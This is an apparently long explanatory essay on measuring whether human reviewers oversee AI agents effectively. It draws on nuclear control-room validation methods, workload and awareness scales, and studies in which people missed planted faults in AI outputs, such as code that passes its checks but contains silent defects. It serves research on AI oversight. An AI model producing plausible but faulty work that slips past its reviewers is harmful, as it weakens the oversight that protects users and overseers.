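Poor test design can produce a false pass. If a strong crew handles all the difficult scenarios and a weak crew handles all the easy ones, both may succeed, even though the weak crew would have failed the difficult ones. O'Hara and colleagues advise giving each crew a similar mix of scenarios and varying the order. They also advise against choosing crews known to be good or choosing scenarios just because they are easy to run.

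Skilled operators can often make up for a poor design by working harder. The plant then stays within its limits, but the operators have less capacity for the next failure. O'Hara and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance at several levels, from the plant's safety functions down to the operators' tasks, situation awareness and workload.

Most researchers assume that two conditions do not differ, then look for evidence that they do. O'Hara and colleagues assume that the system's performance is unacceptable, so the test has to provide evidence that it is acceptable. The choice of starting assumption matters most when the test is weak. If a company assumed that its system was safe until proved otherwise, it could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people. If it has to show that the system is acceptable, testing fewer people makes it harder to pass.

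They also warn against relying on averages, because every individual trial must fall within the acceptable range. If five crews take 4, 4, 5, 5 and 17 minutes to cool a reactor, their average is 7 minutes. That average would meet a 10-minute limit even though one crew exceeded it.

### Where a pass mark can come from

O'Hara and colleagues describe four possible bases for an acceptance criterion. A company that employs people to review an AI agent's actions could use any of them:

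| Basis | What the result is compared with | Example for the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A limit from an engineering analysis | They must stop an unsafe payment in the 60 seconds before the bank sends it |
| Benchmark | The result for a system that people already accept | Their workload must be no higher than with the old approval screen |
| Norm | Results from many earlier evaluations | Their NASA-TLX score must be below the average for similar work |
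| Expert judgement | A limit that specialists choose | Experienced reviewers agree that a mental demand rating above 75 is too high |

A requirement has the closest connection to safety because it starts from the harm. In the earlier example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are unsafe. If the company can tolerate one unsafe action getting through every 100 days, or 0.01 a day, reviewers must stop a share of at least

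1 − 0.01 / 10 = 99.9%.

The company cannot calculate a workload limit in this way. O'Hara and colleagues recognise that some measures have no such requirement, so they expect a validation to combine several bases. They cite NASA-TLX as a measure with norms, and suggest that the aerospace industry has established what NASA-TLX scores mean by using it in many design evaluations. This seems optimistic, because Hart later judged that a usable "redline" was still a long way off.

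The NRC's later guidance separates pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation*). Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is acceptable, while diagnostic measures help the team understand how people performed and why they made errors. For example, the share of unsafe payments that reviewers stop could be a pass/fail measure, and their frustration ratings could help explain the misses.

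The guidance suggests that a project state each measure's role. The project should do this before the test, because otherwise a company could count workload as a pass/fail measure if the scores were low and call it merely diagnostic if they were high.

### A turbine control upgrade

Braarud and colleagues validated a digital turbine control system due to replace an analogue one at a US nuclear plant. It was not a safety system, so they applied the NRC's guidance in reduced form. One crew spent about two days in a simulator and worked through 11 scenarios. The researchers split the crew into two teams and had both teams do two of the scenarios, to get some idea of how much operators vary. They list two supervisors and two reactor operators in their summary, but five people in another passage.

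After each scenario, the operators rated their workload and their own situation awareness. The researchers chose unweighted NASA-TLX for workload and planned to use a short version of SART for awareness, together with ratings of Endsley's three levels. Expert observers rated, from 1 to 6, how acceptably the crew handled its tasks, and the researchers interviewed the crew. They decided that asking factual questions during breaks in the simulation would take too much effort for such a small upgrade, and that self-rated awareness alone could not show whether the upgrade was acceptable.

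Any workload or awareness rating in the worst quarter of its scale counted as a possible deficiency, as did an observer's score of 1 or 2 on a top-priority item. The researchers then reviewed the possible deficiencies and gave each real one a priority. Priority 1 deficiencies could affect safety or the plant's availability, and priority 2 deficiencies could affect the plant's operation or its staff's performance.

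Braarud and colleagues found no priority 1 deficiencies. Their list of priority 2 deficiencies has about 30 entries, including a few duplicates. For example, operators could easily double-click the trackpad by accident and send a command, and a button for stopping the turbine was greyed out when it should always have been available. They concluded that the upgrade was acceptable if the plant dealt satisfactorily with the priority 2 deficiencies.

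The workload ratings seem to have contributed little to this result. The report does not give them, and the researchers relied most on interviews and observations because the simulator could not yet reproduce some malfunctions. The researchers could have learned from a high frustration rating that something was wrong, but they needed to watch or talk to the operators to find out that the trackpad was the problem.

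The worst-quarter rule is a sensible way to decide what to ask operators about, but it would be a poor safety limit because its cutoff is set by the rating scale rather than by conditions in the plant. Braarud and colleagues give no evidence that operators begin to make dangerous errors at 75 out of 100 rather than at 60 or 90.

The researchers considered using the old control system as a benchmark, which can help when nobody knows what level of workload is acceptable. But the new system automatically tests valves that operators of the old one had tested by hand, so a fall in workload would have been easy to predict. It would not have shown whether operators could cope when the automatic test went wrong. The researchers would also have had to decide how large a difference between the two systems mattered in practice.

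### Disputes over measures and statistics

Pedro Trueba Alonso, of the Spanish company Tecnatom, submitted a paper before the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2015 expert workshop on validating control rooms. The paper appears in the agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017). He associates freezing a simulation with research, where conditions need not be realistic. A test for licensing a plant needs realistic scenarios without interruptions, and it has to fit a construction schedule. He therefore thinks such tests can use only some of the measures available to researchers.

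This is hard to reconcile with the NRC's guidance, which focuses on comparing what operators believe about the plant with its true condition. SAGAT requires freezes, and even SPAM's questions would interrupt the operators. Using observers avoids the interruption, but the team then has to infer what operators know from what they say and do.

The organisers also asked whether inferential statistics, which generalise from a sample to a wider population, are meaningful in control-room validation, and what could replace them if not. One paper dealt with reducing requirements and using "clear and simple measures". Another was about whether researchers could use structural equation modelling, which analyses many relationships at once. That method often needs hundreds of participants, while a control-room validation may have only a few crews.

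O'Hara and colleagues explained why ordinary statistics fit validation tests badly. A validation covers many different scenarios, so there may be little data for any one of them. Crews may also keep the plant safe in different ways, so the average may not describe any real crew's approach. They recommend statistical tests where the data allow them, and otherwise a documented judgement about whether the results leave enough margin. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion of a small validation depend largely on the experts who make that judgement.

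### Comparing workload with aircraft already in service

To certify an airliner for two pilots, a manufacturer has to show that two are enough. US rules require the minimum crew to be sufficient for safe operation, considering each crew member's workload, but they do not set a maximum workload score. They list six functions that make up this workload, including navigation, communication and avoiding collisions, and factors that can increase it, such as an emergency or the incapacitation of one pilot.

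Manufacturers have instead compared the new aircraft with one already in service. Analysts can estimate, for both aircraft, how long pilots need for each task and how much time they have. Pilots then fly the new aircraft in normal and abnormal conditions and judge its workload. For the 767, Boeing asked pilots to rate their workload against that in an airliner they already knew.

As with two approval screens, a comparison doesn't need an absolute unit of workload. The older aircraft also has a service record. If two-pilot crews have flown it safely for millions of hours, their workload is probably acceptable in the conditions they flew in.

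But that record reflects training, procedures and air traffic control as well as workload. If these have changed, a similar workload rating for a new aircraft is less reassuring. Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip. If each new model is allowed to score three points worse than the one before, the fifth new model could be 15 points worse than the original. Manufacturers can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same reference aircraft, but that becomes harder as the pilot's job changes. A company that has just created the job of reviewing an AI agent has no reference with a long safety record.

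### Human-based safety claims in the UK

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) focuses on the actions that a safety case depends on. A human-based safety claim relies on people to act, for example by noticing a falling water level and starting a pump within ten minutes. In *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, ONR says companies should classify such actions by their importance to safety, much as they classify equipment. ONR expects more evidence for actions that are important, new or complex.

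Under the guide, a company should have fully substantiated its human-based safety claims by the time it submits its pre-commissioning safety report. For the pump, the company would need to check that the operator can see or hear the alarm, that noise and heat do not interfere, and that the instructions and training match the equipment as built. It would also assess workload in normal operation and during faults to show that there are enough operators.

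ONR says an integrated system validation should test workload and situation awareness, as well as whether operators succeed and how long they take. A low workload score could help show that the operator will be free to start the pump, but the most direct evidence is that operators start it within ten minutes in realistic trials.

Companies must also revisit a claim when one of its assumptions turns out to be wrong. Suppose analysts assumed that two operators would be available, but the trials show that one is usually busy elsewhere. Even if the average workload score was good, the company would have to reassess the claim and might need to change the staffing or have the pump start automatically.

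Inspectors examine individual claims as well as the overall process. When ONR assessed the UK ABWR, a proposed reactor design, it selected human-based safety claims and considered how complete and well substantiated they were. ONR's guide does not prescribe particular methods, so a company that relied on a workload limit would presumably have to justify that limit itself.

### NASA-TLX norms and red lines

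Two reviews provide norms for NASA-TLX. In 2015 Rebecca Grier collected more than 1,000 overall scores from over 200 publications. The median was about 50, and the middle half of the scores ran from about 37 to 60. Morten Hertzum's 2021 review of 556 studies found an average in the low forties. A company whose reviewers average 49 could therefore describe their workload as slightly below the median using Grier's figures, or as above average using Hertzum's.

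Neither comparison shows whether 49 is safe. Half the scores in any collection lie below its median, whether all of the tasks were dangerous or none were. The median also depends on what researchers study. If they published 500 new studies of very demanding tasks, the median would rise, and a company's score of 60 would look better by comparison even though its reviewers caught no more unsafe actions. Scoring methods also differ, and many reports do not state whether the scores were weighted.

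A company can still use norms to spot an unusual result. If its reviewers' workload scores are higher than those in 95% of published studies, it should find out why. But a low percentile is not evidence of safety, since reviewers who approve everything without reading it may also report little workload.

A red line would have to be based on how scores relate to errors. To find one, researchers increase the demands of a task until performance falls, then note the workload score at that point. Gary Reid and Herbert Colle proposed in 1988 that performance begins to suffer at a score of about 40 out of 100 on SWAT, an older alternative to NASA-TLX. Aviation analysts have also considered a crew overloaded if its tasks take more than about 80% of the time available.

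The time limit is easier to interpret, because a person with 12 minutes of work and 10 minutes to do it must delay or drop something. It is less useful for tasks that are mainly thinking or watching. A limit that suits one task may be wrong for another, or for a different person doing the same task.

Individual differences alone could make a red line impractical. Suppose reviewers begin to miss too many unsafe actions at NASA-TLX scores that average 60 but vary between people, with a standard deviation of 15. A limit of 60 would be too high for half of them. To protect 95% of reviewers, the company would need a limit of about

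60 − 1.645 × 15 = 35.

About three quarters of the scores in Grier's collection are higher than that, so the company would reject many workloads that most of its reviewers could handle.

### When "no significant difference" is not enough

To use an old system as a benchmark, a company has to decide how much worse the new one may be. Suppose the hospital whose supervisors watch six AI agents wants to introduce a new screen. It decides in advance that the average SAGAT score may fall by no more than 5 percentage points. Twelve supervisors try both screens, and their average score does not change. The changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points.

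The lower limit of the average change, with one-sided 95% confidence, is

0 − 1.796 × 12 / √12 = −6.2,

where 1.796 is the value from a standard statistical table for 12 people. The results are therefore compatible with an average loss of 6.2 points. This is more than the hospital's 5-point margin, so the new screen fails the test.

The hospital could still truthfully report "no significant difference" between the screens, but that would provide little reassurance. If the new screen really reduced scores by 5 points, a standard test with 12 supervisors would find no significant difference about three times in four.

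Statisticians call the hospital's test a non-inferiority test. Like O'Hara and colleagues' approach, it requires evidence that performance is acceptable. But even if the two screens were equally good, the new one would have only about a 40% chance of passing with 12 supervisors.

To raise this chance to 80%, the hospital would need approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 12² / 5² ≈ 36

supervisors, or about 37 after a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data. Here 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing. If the new screen were 2 points worse, which the hospital has decided to accept, only 3 points of the margin would remain. It would then need about 100.

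The hospital may need fewer supervisors if it asks more questions. Suppose each supervisor answered 36 questions with each screen and had a 70% chance of getting each one right. Luck alone would then give the changes in scores a standard deviation of 10.8 points, which accounts for most of the total of 12. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the total to about 9.3 points, and the hospital would need about 23 supervisors instead of 37. This assumes that the questions are independent and that the extra ones do not change what supervisors pay attention to.

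Passing would show only that the average had not fallen too far. If individual changes follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 12, about a third of supervisors would score at least 5 points lower with the new screen. Much of that could be chance, but some supervisors might really be less aware. The hospital should test them again before concluding that the screen suits everyone.

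The hospital also has to justify the 5-point margin. A 5-point loss might mean that supervisors forgot a few minor details or that they stopped noticing whether backups existed. The hospital could more easily defend a margin on the number of dangerous deletions that supervisors fail to stop, because it can say how much harm each one does.

### What a perfect record can show

Counting failures avoids the problem of what a score means, but it can take a very large test. Suppose the company's reviewers stop all 30 unsafe actions in a trial. If their true miss rate is m and each result is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no misses is

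(1 − m)³⁰.

This chance is 5% when m is 9.5%. A perfect record in 30 trials is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 9.5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company needs enough trials, n, that

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The smallest such number is 299, and the reviewers must stop every unsafe action. A good team could easily fail this test through bad luck. If the company allowed one or two misses, it would need more trials, but good reviewers would have a better chance of passing:

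| Misses allowed | Unsafe actions needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The company has to choose the row before the trial. If it planned for 299 actions, saw one miss and then continued to 473, it would get a second chance to pass, and the test would no longer provide 95% confidence.

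These calculations also assume that results are independent, which they often are not. Ten reviewers could each see 30 unsafe actions, giving 300 in total. But a careless reviewer is likely to miss several, and an action that fools one reviewer may fool the others. A common approximation for repeated results from the same people is

effective number of trials = total trials / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 trials are worth only about 77 independent ones. A perfect record would then be compatible with a miss rate of about 3.8%. The company could not estimate ρ from such a record, because there would be no misses to show whether they cluster in particular people.

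The number of reviewers therefore matters, as well as the number of actions they see. If one reviewer in five is careless, a random group of ten has an 11% chance of including no careless reviewers, and giving the same ten people another 300 actions would not change that.

The turbine validation is an extreme case. If we treat the two halves of the crew as independent teams, finding no serious problem in either is compatible with up to 78% of teams having one. A problem that affects half of all teams has a 75% chance of appearing in at least one of two. A small test can therefore find common problems, but it provides very little evidence that rare ones are absent.

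A stricter requirement needs an even larger test. To show that reviewers stop more than 99.9% of unsafe actions, the company would need 2,995 independent trials without a miss. If one action in ten were unsafe, reviewers would have to check almost 30,000 actions.

The company could use workload or awareness scores to make up for a shortage of trials only if it knew how strongly the scores predict misses among its own reviewers. It could learn this only from trials in which some reviewers missed something, so thirty trials without a miss would not show it.

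## What have studies of people overseeing AI found with these measures?

People who check an AI system's work can find the job easier, trust the system more and still catch fewer of its mistakes. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this in an experiment with 162 members of the public. In other recent experiments, people felt confident about faulty work or gave similar ratings whether they performed well or badly.

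### Tools that make checking easier

Irons and colleagues asked each participant to judge 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers created the wrong answers by asking a language model for plausible but incorrect ones, then matching their style to that of the correct answers.

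One group checked the answers against the full article, a second saw the three most relevant passages, and a third read another AI's explanation of whether each answer was right. Afterwards, everyone rated their workload on four of the six NASA-TLX scales and their trust on the three-item S-TIAS.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
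| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting information (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row follows from the two above it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Correct answers that people accepted count equally towards accuracy and acceptance, so they cancel out when we subtract one from the other. If d is the share of wrong answers caught, then

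accuracy − acceptance = 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d).

For the explanation group, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so d is about 0.41. This weakness did not show in overall accuracy because the group also rejected very few correct answers.

People who read explanations missed about three times as many errors as people who read passages, though the two groups reported almost the same workload. The group that missed more errors also trusted the AI's answers more. Trust in the supporting information barely differed, so a company that only asked reviewers whether they trusted their checking tool would have had no warning of the missed errors.

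Across all participants, trust in the answers correlated with acceptance at 0.57, much higher than the "quite low" average that Patton and Wickens found for automation. But participants rated their trust after the task, so accepting many answers may have led them to conclude that the AI was reliable.

Many participants in the explanation group may have just followed the explanation, because they could not see the article. The researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes said that a wrong answer was wrong. If participants did follow the explanation, the 41% mainly reflects how often it exposed the error. Their workload ratings could not show whether they were careless or misled by the explanation.

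*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects data but does not recommend an answer. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system, classified alerts about network traffic as harmless or as particular kinds of attack. They classified four alerts with all the data, four with only the data the assistant selected, and four while able to switch between the two. The study measured cognitive load with a questionnaire other than NASA-TLX.

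| Measure | All the data | Assistant's selection | Option to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts classified correctly | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Trust in the AI's explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Cognitive load | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |

Trust was slightly lower with the assistant's selection than with all the data, even though accuracy was 21 points higher. Trust was almost identical in the last two conditions, where accuracy again differed by 21 points. Cognitive load was a better guide to accuracy, since it was lowest when accuracy was highest, but it differed little between the first two conditions.

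The accuracy figures are weak evidence. The selection led to 11 more correct classifications out of 52, and seven of those 11 involved one kind of alert, harmless traffic that looked like an attack. The option to switch always came last, so tiredness may have lowered accuracy and raised cognitive load.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues warned in 2020 that subjective measures could mislead people who evaluate AI. In their experiments, people used an AI's advice to judge whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a limit. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people made these decisions. Results from a popular substitute task, in which people predicted what the AI would say, did not either.

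In 2021, Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Similarly, people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues rated the explanations most useful on average, but caught the fewest errors with them.

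### Trust, agreement and bad advice

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) also found that trust and reliance were highest under different conditions. Thirty-four people reviewed real proposed changes to a Python project, with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each one. Their trust was highest, at 3.99 out of 5, when they saw both review comments and detailed explanations next to the code. But they agreed with the AI most often, in 89% of decisions, when they saw the comments without the explanations.

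Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may prompt developers to question the AI more. That could be good or bad, because agreement is desirable only when the recommendation is right.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in AI advice affect doctors' diagnoses. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. The researchers could attribute this difference to the errors because they had planted them and assigned the doctors at random.

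### Confidence in faulty work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed a set of visible checks. In the other two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. For example, one billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

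Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. After they saw how their first three solutions had done, their confidence in the next three was no better at predicting whether they had fixed the defect.

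In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check of their own on the agent's work, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the function ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have shown this, but rerunning the provided example would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it. A company that counted how many tests its reviewers ran would therefore overestimate how well they were checking.

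People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more useful. These averaged 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than other people. Thoroughness ratings might therefore help a company find which tasks a reviewer rushed, but not which reviewers rush most.

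Dissanayake and colleagues also collected NASA-TLX ratings after each task, but their main self-report findings concern confidence and thoroughness. The time people spent on a task was a stronger clue than either to whether they caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone on fixing the defect, so a company could not conclude that making everyone spend ten minutes would improve detection as much as these averages suggest.

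Presenting an agent's work better can raise people's confidence without helping them detect errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm judged answers from a web-search agent, half of which were wrong. They used either a standard record of the agent's steps or a new interface that also listed the task's requirements and marked which ones the agent had met. Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard record and 77% with the new interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

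The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the standard record. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The ticks next to the requirements may have contributed, because they reflected the agent's own reasoning and could be wrong for the same reason as the answer.

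### Effort and time that people misjudge

People may also fail to notice extra effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read six short Java programs, three of them with help from the chatbot Gemini. They then answered questions about each program without Gemini. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses suggest that the main task takes more attention.

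Responses were 11.2% slower in the tasks with AI and still 6.9% slower during the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available. NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly, and students answered about 3.2 of the four questions correctly with or without AI. White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort.

The NASA-TLX questionnaire was more likely than the analysis of response times to miss a small difference, because 20 students doing six tasks could supply at most 120 scores, while the analysis used 8,048 responses. Students also filled in the questionnaire after answering the questions without AI, which may have weakened any effect of the chatbot on their ratings. The equal results on the questions give a company little reassurance, because understanding a program differs from finding a fault in it, and many students had full marks.

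Developers can also misjudge how long their work takes. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

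METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggests that newer tools may have reversed the slowdown. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. Many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. But the follow-up does not show that developers now judge their own speed better, so the original gap between believed and measured speed is still a reason to doubt self-reports.

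### How overseeing AI differs from running a control room

Most of these experiments were short, and many participants were students or members of the public. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe most research on AI oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Realistic testing has a longer history in control rooms, but several features of AI oversight make the methods used there hard to transfer.

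An AI system's output can look right and still be wrong. A control-room operator often has a known limit to compare a reading with, such as a maximum turbine speed. The billing function had no such limit. It ran, passed the checks and gave believable totals, so a participant had to think of refunds before she could find the fault. An awareness question could have tested whether she knew the code had passed its checks, but knowing that would not have helped her.

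There may also be no agreed true state to ask about. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked an agent to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website. Only one of ten attempts gave the expected answer, but the researchers considered three others reasonable. One participant noticed an error and accepted it, and some people changed what they wanted after seeing the agent's answer. SAGAT works well for questions such as which files an agent deleted, but before asking whether the agent's list is complete, researchers have to decide what the user meant, and the user may change her mind.

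The company may also replace the model behind its agent a month after the trial. Its reviewers' trust scores would then describe a system they no longer use. An improved model may also make the remaining faults harder to catch. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, an update that removed the visible failures but not the silent defects would also remove what keeps reviewers alert.

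Finally, one person may watch many agents. If each agent sends 15 requests an hour and each request takes a minute to check, a reviewer can check everything from four agents but not from five. With five, she has to choose which agent to neglect, and her average awareness score could be high even if she knew nothing about that agent. METR had a related problem in its follow-up because some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

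### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
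- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws.

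Article 14 sets no minimum trust or awareness score, maximum workload or required detection rate, so a provider has to decide what evidence would show that overseers have these abilities. A questionnaire might show that overseers know about automation bias, but knowing about it may not protect them from it. Participants in the coding study knew the checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects. To test whether overseers can stop a system, a provider could start a harmful action in a simulation and time how long they take to stop it.

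### Planting known faults

The most direct way to test whether overseers meet their duty to notice anomalies is to plant known faults among ordinary outputs. Each decision then has one of four outcomes: rejecting a faulty output is a hit, accepting a faulty output is a miss, rejecting a sound output is a false alarm, and accepting a sound output is a correct acceptance.

Hits alone can be misleading, because someone who rejected everything would never miss a fault. Signal detection theory uses the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F to separate two things. Sensitivity, d′, is how well someone tells faulty outputs from sound ones. Bias is how far she leans towards accepting or rejecting when she is unsure:

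d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive bias means she leans towards accepting.

We can apply this to the figures from Irons and colleagues, again assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

| Supporting information | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Bias |
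|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |

These figures are rough because they come from group averages. They suggest that people with explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as those without them, but were much more inclined to accept an answer. A company might respond by telling reviewers to reject anything they are unsure about.

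That advice would be useless if the reviewers were copying the explanations, because they would have no doubts of their own to act on. If the explanations identified 41% of the errors and wrongly marked 2% of the correct answers as errors, a reviewer who always agreed with them would produce exactly the same figures. To find out whether reviewers were copying, the company could also give them the source text and see whether they caught errors that the explanations had presented as correct.

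Small tests can also produce misleading values of d′. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, false alarms fell from two to zero, which makes the uncorrected d′ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to each total. With this correction, d′ rises from about 1.4 to 2.2. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers both times, so the apparent improvement in sensitivity comes entirely from two fewer false alarms.

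The choice of faults matters even more. In the coding study, people fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task, so a company could make the same reviewers look good or bad by choosing different faults. It should draw faults from the agent's real failures where it can, include some that pass every automatic check, and report results separately for each kind of fault. Someone who did not design the test should also confirm that each fault is real and that a reviewer could detect it from the information on her screen.

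Outputs that the company assumes are sound may contain faults. If a reviewer rejects one, an independent expert should examine it before anyone records a false alarm. The company must also count the faults reviewers stop, not just those they suspect. In the coding study, people recognised 30 of the silent defects while testing the code but failed to fix four of them.

The company also needs a way to block any planted fault that a reviewer approves, and it should keep planted faults rare, as real ones are.

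### Two overseers with the same scores

Suppose Maya and Tom each review 1,000 actions by an AI agent, 100 of which contain planted faults. Maya misses ten faults and Tom misses 30. Both have the same overall NASA-TLX workload score (45) and the same TIAS trust score (5.2), so these scores can't be used to tell which of them missed more faults.

Tom's false alarms show what kind of problem he has. The table gives Maya's results and two possible sets of results for Tom:

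| Result | Maya | Tom, if he is reluctant to reject | Tom, if he cannot tell faults apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| TIAS score | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Faults caught, out of 100 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 90 | 19 | 270 |
| d′ | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.05 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the first case, Tom is as good as Maya at telling faulty actions from sound ones, but he rejects an action only when he is almost certain it is faulty. If he were as willing to reject actions as Maya, he would also catch 90% of the faults, but he would raise about 70 more false alarms.

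In the second case, encouraging him to reject more would make him reject too many sound actions. With a d′ of 1.05, he would have to reject about 59% of them to catch 90% of the faults. He needs training, more time or a screen that shows him more of what the agent is doing.

The company could not tell these cases apart using either questionnaire or the hit rate alone, since Tom catches 70 faults in both cases. It also needs to plant enough faults to be confident that he is worse than Maya. With only ten faults, she might miss one and he might miss three, but that difference could easily happen by chance even if they were equally good.

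### What approval rates cannot show

Companies that run AI agents already have records of how often people approve the agents' requests. In March 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. The company was concerned that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve so many.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. People also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds, so an interruption does not show that someone caught a fault.

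Approval rates also depend on what people are approving. In METR's 2025 trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They were judging whether code was good enough to use, whereas a Claude Code user may only be agreeing to let the agent run a test, so the difference between 44% and 93% does not show that METR's developers were more careful.

A high approval rate is compatible with both excellent and useless oversight. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of which are unsafe, and reviewers approve 93%. The 700 requests they refuse could include all 100 unsafe ones or none of them. If they approved 99.5%, they would refuse only 50, so at least 50 unsafe requests would get through. But the company could work this out only if it knew how many requests were unsafe, which it can't learn from the approval rate.

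The company could look for missed faults by having experts check a random sample of approved requests. In the first case, there would be 9,300 of these. If the experts checked 300 and found nothing unsafe, as many as 1% of the approved requests, or about 93, could still be unsafe. That would be nearly all of the unsafe requests the agent had made. Planting 300 faults would take the experts a similar amount of checking, but the company would learn much more about how many faults its reviewers catch.
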